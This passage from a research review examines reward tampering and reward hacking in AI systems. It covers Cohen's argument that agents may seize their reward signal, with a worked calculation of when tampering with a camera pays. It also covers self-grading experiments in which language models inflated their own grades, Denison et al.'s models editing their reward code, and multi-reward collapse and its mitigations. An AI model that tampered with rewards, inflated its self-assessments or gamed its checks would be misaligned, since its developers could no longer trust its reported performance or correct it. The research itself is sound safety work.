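Byrnes expects something in between. In his account, the brain gives credit for an unexpected reward mainly to thoughts that became active just before it. A child learns that eating sweets leads to reward, and only years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the reward. By then the child already expects the reward from eating sweets, so it no longer comes as a surprise that could make the brain signals attractive. Byrnes thinks many people have a mild desire for the feeling of reward, but almost nobody desires only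 that, because everything else would have to lose its value first. He expects an AI system's desire to seize its reward signal to compete with its other desires in the same way.

A simple learning rule of the kind used to model animal conditioning shows why the order of learning matters. The example is invented. An agent practises $n$ tasks equally often, and each success brings a reward of 1. Let $v_i$ be the value it has learned to attach to task $i$, and $s$ the value it attaches to the reward signal itself. After each success at task $i$, both values rise by the same fraction $\alpha$ of the reward that they did not predict:

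$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\alpha(1-v_i-s),\qquad s\leftarrow s+\alpha(1-v_i-s).$$

The signal is present in every task, so $s$ rises whenever any task value rises. If all the values start at zero, $s$ always equals the sum of the task values, and learning stops when $s=n/(n+1)$ and each $v_i=1/(n+1)$.

| Training | Value of each task | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten tasks with the same signal | 0.09 | 0.91 |
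| Ten tasks, 90% learned before the agent knows of the signal | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Ten tasks, fully learned before the agent knows of the signal | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ten tasks, each with a signal of its own | 0.50 | 0.50 for each signal |

An agent in the second row would rather have the signal without a task than any one task without the signal, so it is a reward optimiser by Turner's definition. Turner notes that broad training could produce such an agent, because it can strengthen thoughts about reward in every task but thoughts about mazes only in mazes. Language models resemble the agents in this row more than those in the two rows below, because they know about reward from the start.

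Separate reward channels appear to help in the last row, where no signal is worth more than its task. But this depends on the agent having no concept that covers all the signals. If it also notices a total score that rises with every success, the total acquires a value of 0.83 and each task only 0.08. The total is a step that all the signals share, like the computer that collects data from several sensors. The rule is a crude model of conditioning, and neural networks do not follow it exactly, so the numbers indicate only a tendency.

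### When the reward is a message about something else

Cohen's argument starts with an agent that tries to work out what its reward depends on. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, he imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

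Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward depending either on how good the world is or on the number that reaches it through the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was what satisfied people. An agent that accepts this idea has a reason to take control of sending the reward.

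A rough calculation shows how little the agent has to believe it. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and the agent considers the camera explanation only 1% likely. It can test this by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens. If the test fails, the agent loses one step's reward. If it works, the agent gains an extra 0.4 per step for the $n$ steps that remain, including the test. The test is worthwhile when

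$$0.01\times0.4\,n>0.99\times0.6,$$

which holds for any task with at least 149 steps left. Physical barriers, or a penalty for touching the equipment, would raise the cost of the test.

Cohen's and Turner's arguments can both be right because they concern different kinds of agent. Cohen and his co-authors analyse an idealised agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans accordingly. Turner doubts that ordinary training produces an agent whose goal is whatever explains its reward.

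In the podcast, one of the hosts suggests giving the agent several numbers, such as GDP, self-reported life satisfaction and life expectancy, and says a single number could summarise them. Cohen replies that showing the agent GDP would probably be strictly worse than showing it how good the world is, because people care about more than GDP. His reply is about what the numbers measure. The problem of the camera also remains, because each number has to reach the agent through some equipment and leaves the agent with the same two explanations.

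Giving an agent a list of separate rewards can even make it easier for the agent to test whether tampering works. Suppose three cameras film three boxes, all showing 0.6. If the agent receives the three readings separately, a card in front of one camera changes one reading, and the agent learns that tampering works. If it receives only the minimum, the same card doesn't change the reward, and the agent has to cover all three cameras to learn this. Designers who give an agent a vector-valued reward so that it can learn faster therefore also help it learn which channels it can falsify.

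Cohen and colleagues discuss five other ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about each: agents that look only a short way ahead, agents that imitate people, quantilising agents, agents that avoid risk, and agents that infer the goal from people's behaviour.

### Several reward signals in one brain

Animals provide a different model of what several rewards could do. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes considers a young bird learning to sing. A better song should bring more reward for the movements that produced it, but a worse song should make it more rewarding to keep practising instead of looking for food. No single signal can do both jobs. Byrnes describes one evolved solution, in which the part of the brain that controls the movements and the part that decides how to spend time receive separate signals.

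Each of these rewards trains a different part of the animal, and no aggregator combines them, so a part that learns from one gains nothing directly by raising another. Byrnes suggests a similar arrangement for AI systems. A system that designs solar panels might learn to mislead people if that helped it build better panels. He would therefore train the part that chooses its words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication, which would not depend on the panels. He has no detailed plan and warns that the parts might try to trick or hack one another.

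Brains also protect the machinery that calculates reward. According to Byrnes, the brainstem and hypothalamus, which do much of this calculation, appear to learn little or nothing during an animal's life. If reward trained them, they could learn to signal high reward whatever happened. He gives the example of a camper frightened by a huge spider. Learning from the fright should make the camper less keen on camping, but not worse at recognising spiders. He argues that animals avoid this problem because their perceptual systems learn to predict what happens next rather than to increase reward.

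This protects reward from the animal's own learning but not from an implanted electrode. According to Africa and Ting's summary, Olds and Milner's rats, which had electrodes in the septal area and other brain regions, compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards like food. Rats have several drives, but that did not prevent the self-stimulation.

The implication for separate channels depends on where the electrode acts. If it makes a single drive appear satisfied, such as hunger, the rat should neglect its food but still drink when it is thirsty. If it acts on a later signal that combines all the drives, stimulation should compete with every drive. A rat that ignores food fits either explanation. The compulsive repetition fits a shared signal better, because a drive with a target should stop motivating the rat to press the lever once its reading reaches the target.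 A clearer test would be to offer the same rat food when it was hungry, water when it was thirsty and warmth when it was cold, each time with the electrode's lever available.

Byrnes describes one main reward signal that reaches many areas of the brain, which makes it plausible that the separate drives act through a shared stage. An electrode that raised this signal would bypass all of those drives, however well the brain calculated each one.

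The rat experiments do not settle the dispute between Turner and his critics. The experimenters gave the rats a way to stimulate themselves, and each stimulation strengthened the preceding behaviour. Turner warns about this accident, in which an agent presses the button before it can foresee the effect. The experiments show how strongly an animal can pursue a signal once it has found one, but not whether an animal that had never felt the stimulation would seek it.

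### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave language models the simplest possible way to seize a reward. The model answers a question and then gives its answer a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. In their *self-grading* setup, that grade is the reward:

$$\text{observed reward}=g,\qquad \text{intended reward}=\text{quality of the answer}.$$

A model can always give itself the top grade of 1, even for nonsense. This meets the conditions of their dominance lemma, under which an agent that maximises observed reward should always choose a sure maximum over honest work that earns less. The lemma therefore predicts that models will learn to give themselves the top grade.

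They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Africa and Ting compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, the model gave no grade and received the external score as its reward.
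- In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but its reward was still the external score.
- In the self-grade condition, the model's reward was its own grade.

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After each round, training made that round's output more likely if its reward was above the recent average and less likely if it was below. The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade counted as the reward.

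Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average external score. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not. Llama's self-awarded reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The effect was weaker where answers were clearly right or wrong. On film reviews, grade inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. In the honest condition, it was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

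The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is the best evidence that control of the reward drove the inflation. The 0.55 is harder to interpret. A good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so a model could rate such a summary fairly and still appear overconfident. The honest condition also gave the models no reward for accurate grades, so training did not directly push the grades toward accuracy.

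Llama's external score fell in the self-grade condition, where a better summary earned nothing extra unless it led the model to give a higher grade. The model could therefore neglect the task without giving up reward, whereas the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid gives up reward when it takes a detour to tamper. Mistral still solved about 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But only the grade earned reward in this condition, so Mistral may have kept an ability that training did not erase.

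The results fit the lemma, but they also fit Turner's account. A model that happened to give itself a high grade received a high reward, and training made high grades more common. The model did not need to want reward, or even to know that the grade controlled the reward.

Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade, but they warn that this may not be enough for models that understand their own situation. Even if the grade didn't affect its reward, such a model might give itself high grades to gain people's trust, to influence whether its developers deploy it, or to affect which data they select for later training. Africa and Ting did not test this, and their experiment covered only two fairly small models and one very simple form of tampering.

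### Adding an external score to the grade

Africa and Ting did not train a model on its own grade and the external score together. Their setup would suit a direct comparison between one reward and several, because the number of channels could change while the task and the means of tampering stayed the same. Suppose that a summary has an external score of 0.20, that an honest grade is also 0.20, and that the model cannot falsify the external score:

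| Reward | With an honest grade | With a grade of 1 | Gain from inflating the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade alone | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean of grade and external score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Minimum of grade and external score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The mean halves the gain and gives the model some incentive to improve its summaries. The minimum removes the gain, but a model that began by overrating itself might keep doing so, because every grade from 0.20 to 1 earns the same reward.

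The results of training could still differ from these predictions. A model can raise its grade by changing one number, while learning to write better summaries takes many rounds. Under the mean, it might learn to inflate its grade first and improve its summaries later, or not at all. Finding out how much this matters would require an experiment, because it can't be calculated from the payoffs alone.

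### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI safety gridworlds into text so that language models could play them. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not describe the goal, the rewards or the safety problem. The researchers recorded the observed reward and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. Each of four models played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

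The environment closest to reward tampering was Tomato Watering, where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Three of the four models received more reward than they earned by watering. For the two GPT models, Çağatan and Zhao consider this consistent with exploiting the false observations. But none of the models came close to the maximum observed reward, which the researchers estimate at about 55 based on the original gridworlds, where episodes had a different length limit. Even if the real maximum were half as high, GPT-5-mini would have earned only about half of it. An agent that aimed at observed reward and understood the bucket would have stayed in it. These models had received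 no description of the rewards, so some of them may have stepped into the bucket without knowing what it did.

Good scores can be just as misleading. In another environment, a tile marked "I" may switch the agent off, and the hidden score is high if the agent does not avoid this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the "I" for an item to collect. When the episode ended, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

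Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. The four training environments did not include Tomato Watering, so the training results are about reward gaming rather than tampering. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom in these environments and showed no comparable gap between observed reward and hidden score. Training produced such a gap. In a task with a shortcut penalised only when a supervisor is present, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25.

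In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to step on and off a single arrow. Their observed reward was about 22 and their hidden score ended near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on the first rewarding habit they found and never tried a lap. Their figures also suggest that laps offered little extra reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did complete laps, had an observed reward of only about 24, so a model that maximized only reward would have gained little by switching.

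Several changes to the training did not help. The researchers gave credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompted the models to explore, showed them more of their own past moves and rewarded more varied outputs. The models took longer to settle on the shortcut when prompted to explore, but they still did. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever behaviour leads to it. It also shows that a system can do badly by its designers' standards without having reward as its goal.

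Çağatan and Zhao trained every model on a single reward, so their results don't show whether separate reward channels would have changed what the models learned. A channel that counted completed laps would help in Boat Race, but only because it would correct an incomplete specification.

### Rewriting the reward function

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then placed them in a new environment where they could edit the code that computed their reward. Some models edited this code in a small fraction of 1% of trials, although they had never been trained to do so. Retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate this behavior, and neither did training them to be harmless.

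Turner regards the low rate as support for his view, because the models nearly always left alone a reward function they could easily have changed. It is less reassuring for a system that runs often. If a model tampered in, say, one task in a thousand, it would tamper about a thousand times in a million tasks. If its developers were still training it on the altered reward, each successful attempt would make further tampering more likely. An agent that rarely tampers at first may do so often later, even if reward was never its goal.

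In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded Denison and colleagues' study and 18 others. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They gave Denison and colleagues' study a middle grade, "proceed with caution", on all three questions. The only other study of reward hacking in the review, which found reasoning models gaming their instructions, received a better grade on the first question and the same grade on the other two.

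The reviewers conclude that reward hacking in the sense relevant to losing control of AI is "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. Their main doubt is whether models would tamper without the special training or prompts that the experimenters used. They also find that the evidence is, on balance, against models understanding their own situation, the ability that Africa and Ting's warning depends on, though more generous scoring can reverse that judgement. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

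If an agent broke out of a test environment to find out how the scorer worked, that would not be clear evidence that it wanted reward. It might want a high score for its own sake, want to complete the task but be unsure what counts as success, or have been rewarded in earlier training for working out how tests operate. Turner makes a similar point about models that mention reward in their reasoning, since they could do so from any of several motives. He proposes offering a trained system a choice between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward. He would count the system as a reward optimiser if it took the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task, tried to influence the signal itself, and had learned to do this from standard training.

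## Language models trained on several rewards at once

Developers often train a language model on several rewards together, such as one for correct answers, one for short answers and one for tidy formatting. Recent experiments show what such a model learns when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They concern reward gaming rather than tampering, because every reward signal works as designed. They are still relevant to tampering, because a reward signal the agent controls is an extreme case of an easy one, where a single act earns the full reward every time. If a way of combining rewards fails when one is easy to earn, it is unlikely to work when the agent can take control of one.

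### When one reward is easier to earn

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, reduce the problem to two channels. The primary channel shows 1 if the model's answer is correct. The auxiliary channel shows 1 if the answer has some further property, such as being short. The model can give three kinds of response:

- A null response earns neither reward.
- An auxiliary-favouring response always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary one with probability $\eta$.
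- A primary-favouring response earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing the rest of the time.

So $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ how often real effort at the task succeeds.

The training method is GRPO, which is common for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a fixed rule $f$ combines each answer's rewards into one score. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers more likely if this adjusted score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

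Suppose $f$ is symmetric in the channels, never falls when a channel rises, and is higher when one channel is satisfied than when none is. Li and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, the probability of the auxiliary-favouring response tends to 1. This holds from any starting point where every response has nonzero probability, even if the primary response is initially much more likely. The theorem describes the average update at each step and ignores random variation from sampling.

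The proof compares the two useful responses. With probability $\eta$ both earn both rewards, so neither has an advantage. The rest of the time, the auxiliary-favouring response earns one reward for certain, and the primary-favouring response earns an equally valuable one only with probability $\rho$. The difference in expected score is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)],$$

which is positive. Because a higher score never lowers an answer's standing in its group, the auxiliary-favouring response receives the stronger push at every stage of training.

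The harm can take a while to appear. In one calculation, $\rho$ is 0.9, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the model starts with a 45% chance of giving the primary-favouring response and a 5% chance of giving the auxiliary-favouring one. If the intended reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the primary-favouring response scores 0.83 and the auxiliary-favouring one scores 0.19. The intended reward rises at first, as null responses become rarer, and then falls towards 0.19. After about 10,000 updates, the model gives the auxiliary-favouring response 99% of the time.

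Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If the intended reward weights the primary channel by $w_P$ and the auxiliary one by $w_A$, the change lowers the intended reward only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. It would not be a failure for designers who cared equally about both channels.

### Short answers and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained real models on mathematics problems, with correctness as the primary reward. In one setting, the second reward went to answers shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). In another, it went to answers that ended in a negative number, although only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. Their method, *trust-anchored gating*, counts the second reward only when the answer is correct.

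The results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, give the share of new problems that at least one of four attempts solved:

| Reward used in training | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Mean of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
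| 90% correctness, 10% second reward | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

The nine-token answers contained only a template and a guessed number. The untrained model probably did badly because its answers hit the 512-token limit, so even guessing was an improvement.

Other tasks and models gave similar results. When Li and colleagues rewarded programs for running fast, models wrote programs that exited almost immediately without solving the problem. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on the sum of correctness and the negative-answer reward performed about as well as one trained on correctness alone for most of its training. Its accuracy then fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 for the other model, so a developer who stopped checking halfway through would have missed the failure.

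Adding a brevity reward lowered accuracy under gating too. Two Llama models reached an accuracy of 0.766 when trained on correctness alone, but 0.657 and 0.627 when trained with gating and a brevity reward.

### Low scores by the rule's own measure

The theorem does not cover the minimum, because a minimum gives nothing for satisfying one channel. Nor does it cover unequal weights. Both failed anyway in the brevity setting, and the published figures allow a check on why. The table below takes the accuracy and brevity of the trained models on single attempts and scores them by each rule:

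| Rule | Model trained on this rule | Gated model, scored by the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.21 | 0.33 |

Under the mean, guessing briefly earned more reward than the gated model's behaviour. Under the other two rules it earned much less, so an agent that chose the best-scoring behaviour would not have guessed. The models trained with those two rules learned to guess anyway.

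When the rewards have unequal weights, Li and colleagues trace the problem to dividing by the standard deviation. If a group has eight answers to a hard problem, none correct and two short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1, the two short answers score 0.1 and the other six score 0. After rescaling, each short answer is 1.73 standard deviations above the average, as it would be with a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. The small weight therefore has no effect on problems that the model never solves. In the negative-answer setting with a smaller model, lowering the weight to as little as 0.1 delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

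A variant of GRPO that omits the division also collapsed when trained on the mean, so the scaling does not fully explain the collapse. Another weakness of the minimum is that it gives a long correct answer no reward, the same as a wrong one, so the model gets no credit for solving a problem until it can do so in under 200 tokens. A short guess is right about a fifth of the time and then gets the full reward. Gating avoids this by giving half credit for a correct answer of any length.

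This result qualifies the earlier finding that when the reward is the minimum of several channels and one of them is secured, an agent gains nothing by seizing the others. Correctness was in effect secured here, because the model could raise it only by giving right answers. It did cap the reward, but the model settled at a correctness score far below what it could have achieved. Training may still lead a model to take a shortcut that no longer increases the reward.

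### If the easy channel is a seized one

Li and colleagues do not discuss tampering, so what follows is an inference from their model. Suppose the response that favours the auxiliary reward is an act of tampering that fixes that reward at 1, regardless of the answer's quality. Under any rule that meets the theorem's conditions, training then converges on tampering unless honest work always succeeds. For example, if the rewards are incompatible and honest work succeeds 60% of the time, it earns one reward in 60% of attempts, while tampering earns one in every attempt.

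Real training might still never lead to tampering. The theorem covers even very rare acts, but, as Turner argues, training can't reinforce an act that the model never tries. If a model would tamper once in ten million responses and training uses 100,000, there is about a 1% chance that it tampers at all. The change can also be very slow. In one of Li and colleagues' calculations, with highly compatible rewards, the auxiliary-favouring response takes a million updates to rise from 1% to 99%. Their model also leaves out any penalty for tampering, and a large enough penalty would cancel the gain.

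Gating changes the calculation. With one auxiliary reward, the gated score is

$$R_P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $R_P$ and $R_A$ are the two readings and $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. In the main experiments $\lambda$ was 1, so a correct answer scored 0.5, a correct and short one scored 1, and a wrong one scored 0. Li and colleagues prove that, in their two-channel model, training on this score converges on the primary-favouring response for any positive $\lambda$, provided that $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ below 1. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives similar practical advice, which is to gate the reward on correctness once a model has learned to exploit a reward with several objectives.

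Under this rule, an agent that tampers with the auxiliary channel instead of doing the task earns nothing, but one that does both still gains, because the false reading doubles the score of every correct answer that was not actually short. Suppose an honest agent answers 60% of problems correctly, always at length, and so scores 0.3 on average. Even if tampering takes effort away from the task, it raises the agent's score as long as accuracy stays above 30%. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this incentive. At $\lambda = 0.25$, accuracy would have to stay above 48%.

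Like the minimum, the gate works only if at least one channel is secure from tampering. For the gate, this must be the channel that controls it, which Li and colleagues call the anchor. If the agent fixes the correctness reading at 1, a blank answer counts as both correct and short, so it gets the full score.

Their method for choosing the anchor helps somewhat. It trains a copy of the model on each channel alone for 300 steps and measures how far each copy's writing has moved from what the original model would have written. The channel that moved the model least becomes the anchor. This assumes that exploiting a flawed reward usually takes behaviour that the original model almost never showed. The method chose correctness as the anchor in every setting tested. With Qwen3-4B, for example, training on brevity alone moved the model about four times as far per token as training on correctness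 alone.

The method should therefore not choose a channel that the model can seize only by doing something unusual, but it would favour one that the model can seize by doing what it already tends to do. In Li and colleagues' simplified model, the distance after full training is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the original probability of the response that the channel rewards. Suppose a model already gives itself the top grade 80% of the time and takes a problem-solving approach 10% of the time. The distances are 0.22 for the self-awarded grade and 2.3 for correctness, so the self-awarded grade would become the anchor. This is a realistic worry, because Africa and Ting found that models overrated their summaries even when the grade earned them no reward. A short trial could also end before the model discovers how to seize a channel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance does not guarantee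 that a channel matches the intended reward.

### Weights that follow the weakest reward

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar collapse during training. They trained models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, correct formatting and length control. Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose by 0.696, which more than offset the fall in accuracy.

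Yuan and colleagues explain this in two stages. A summed reward gives the same score to a correct but badly formatted answer as to a wrong but well-formatted one, so the score doesn't distinguish correctness from good formatting. Formatting and length are easier, so the model learns them first. Once most answers are short, tidy and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer to compare the others with, and the model gets little information about how to recover.

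Their remedy recalculates the weights during training. A reward gets more weight if its average is below that of the others, if it varies a lot, or if it has stopped improving. Suppose accuracy averages 0.09 and the other two rewards 0.94 each. With the published settings, this difference in averages alone would move the weights from 1 each to about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A wrong answer that satisfied both of the other rewards would then score 0.4 instead of 2.

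The results are averages over three sets of test problems, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Format | Length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, fixed equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
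| DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Fixed weights made Qwen3-4B worse at mathematics than before training. Adaptive weights reversed this decline but lowered the format score by about 24 points and the length score by 25. Yuan and colleagues attribute these losses to hard problems, where long reasoning often reaches the length limit before the model can finish its answer in the required format. The unweighted average of the three scores fell from 75.4 to 66.8, so adaptive weights are an improvement only for designers who value accuracy more than format and length. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights lowered format and length scores hardly at all, and even fixed weights nearly doubled accuracy.

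Yuan and colleagues did not test tampering, but adaptive weights would give some protection if an agent seized one reward channel. If the agent fixed the format reading at 1 while accuracy and length stayed at 0.3, the first signal would cut the weight on format to about 0.09. But if the agent seized the accuracy channel, the same calculation would reduce the weight on accuracy. Because the weights depend on the agent's behaviour, an agent that understood the rule could also do badly on one channel to raise that channel's weight later. Yuan and colleagues note that their method does not validate the rewards themselves.

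### Where extra rewards helped

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. When the only reward was GenEval, an automatic check of whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for, the models soon learned to draw the right objects against plain or missing backgrounds. Adding a second reward that predicts which images people prefer restored fuller scenes and kept the right objects.

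The second reward made the exploitation milder and delayed it, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. They also tried the usual remedy of penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. This slowed training, but the model showed much the same faults once it reached the same reward as a model trained without the penalty. Their evidence for the benefit of a second reward comes from comparing images by eye. The scores they report for training on several rewards measure only performance on those rewards, so they can't reveal a fault that none of the rewards measures.

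In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that their training method resists answers that exploit one dimension of the reward at the expense of the rest. The reward comes from a network that compares pairs of answers along three dimensions, which it learns from preference judgements. The method rescales the scores on each dimension separately within a group of answers, so that no dimension dominates just because its numbers are larger. It then adds the rescaled scores using weights that depend on the prompt.

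Let $A_l$ be the rescaled score of a balanced answer on dimension $l$, $A'_l$ that of an answer that exploits dimension $j$, and $\lambda_l$ the weights. The balanced answer wins if

$$\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_l\,(A_l-A'_l)>\lambda_j\,(A'_j-A_j).$$

The inequality holds when the exploiting answer's losses on the other dimensions outweigh its gain on the one it exploits. With equal weights, an answer that gains 1.5 on one dimension and loses 0.8 on each of two others scores lower overall than the balanced answer, but one that loses only 0.5 on each scores higher. The inequality just restates that the balanced answer has the higher total, so it gives the condition for resisting exploitation without showing that a given system meets it. A single reward computed as an ordinary weighted sum would favour the balanced answer under the same condition.

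Rescaling limits how much one dimension can contribute, because in a group of eight, no answer can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, however large its raw score. But it does not reliably prevent collapse. Li and colleagues tested a method that rescales each channel separately and adds the results. With the brevity reward, the model trained this way solved 21.7% of the problems, about the same as with the plain mean.

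Umer and colleagues therefore add a controller that measures how much of the variation between answers comes from each dimension. When these shares move too far from their starting values, the controller reduces the weight on dimensions whose share has grown and keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

With this controller, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 56.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, after three rounds of training. The same model won 41.9% when trained on an ordinary single-number reward and 44.2% when trained on a one-dimensional version of the new method. Without the controller, performance declined in longer training, and the gap between training with and without it had grown to 8.65 points by the fifth round, so having several dimensions did not prevent the decline by itself. An automated judge decided all the comparisons, and the experiments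 used one starting model and one preference dataset.

### What the shortcut loses on the other channels

The inequality also explains the failures. In Li and colleagues' model, moving from the primary-favouring to the auxiliary-favouring response gains $1-\eta$ on the auxiliary channel and loses $(1-\eta)\rho$ on the primary one. With equal weights on the raw rewards, the loss cannot outweigh the gain, because $\rho$ is a probability and so is at most 1. A model that seldom earned the correctness reward loses little of it by giving a short, wrong answer.

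The second reward for images probably did better because it is graded. Every image gets a preference score, so a bare background lowers the score immediately, whereas a careless answer to a problem the model could not have solved loses no reward. Rewards that rise together cause fewer problems for a similar reason. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all scored by one reward model. Fixed equal weights raised the average from 57.9 to 78.9 without a collapse, and adaptive weights raised it by only a further 0.6.

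The learning algorithm also matters. On the mathematics task, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with PPO, an older method that uses a second network to estimate the value of each answer, as well as with GRPO. With the same three equally weighted rewards, the model's final accuracy was 54.3 under PPO and 37.5 under GRPO. The length of training matters too, since the 30-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training.

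Tampering can be harder to discourage than the shortcuts in these experiments, because an agent can tamper with one reward without lowering the others. An image model that left out the background to pass GenEval lost some of its preference score. A model that could write its own GenEval result could still draw whatever people liked best, so the preference reward would not discourage the tampering.
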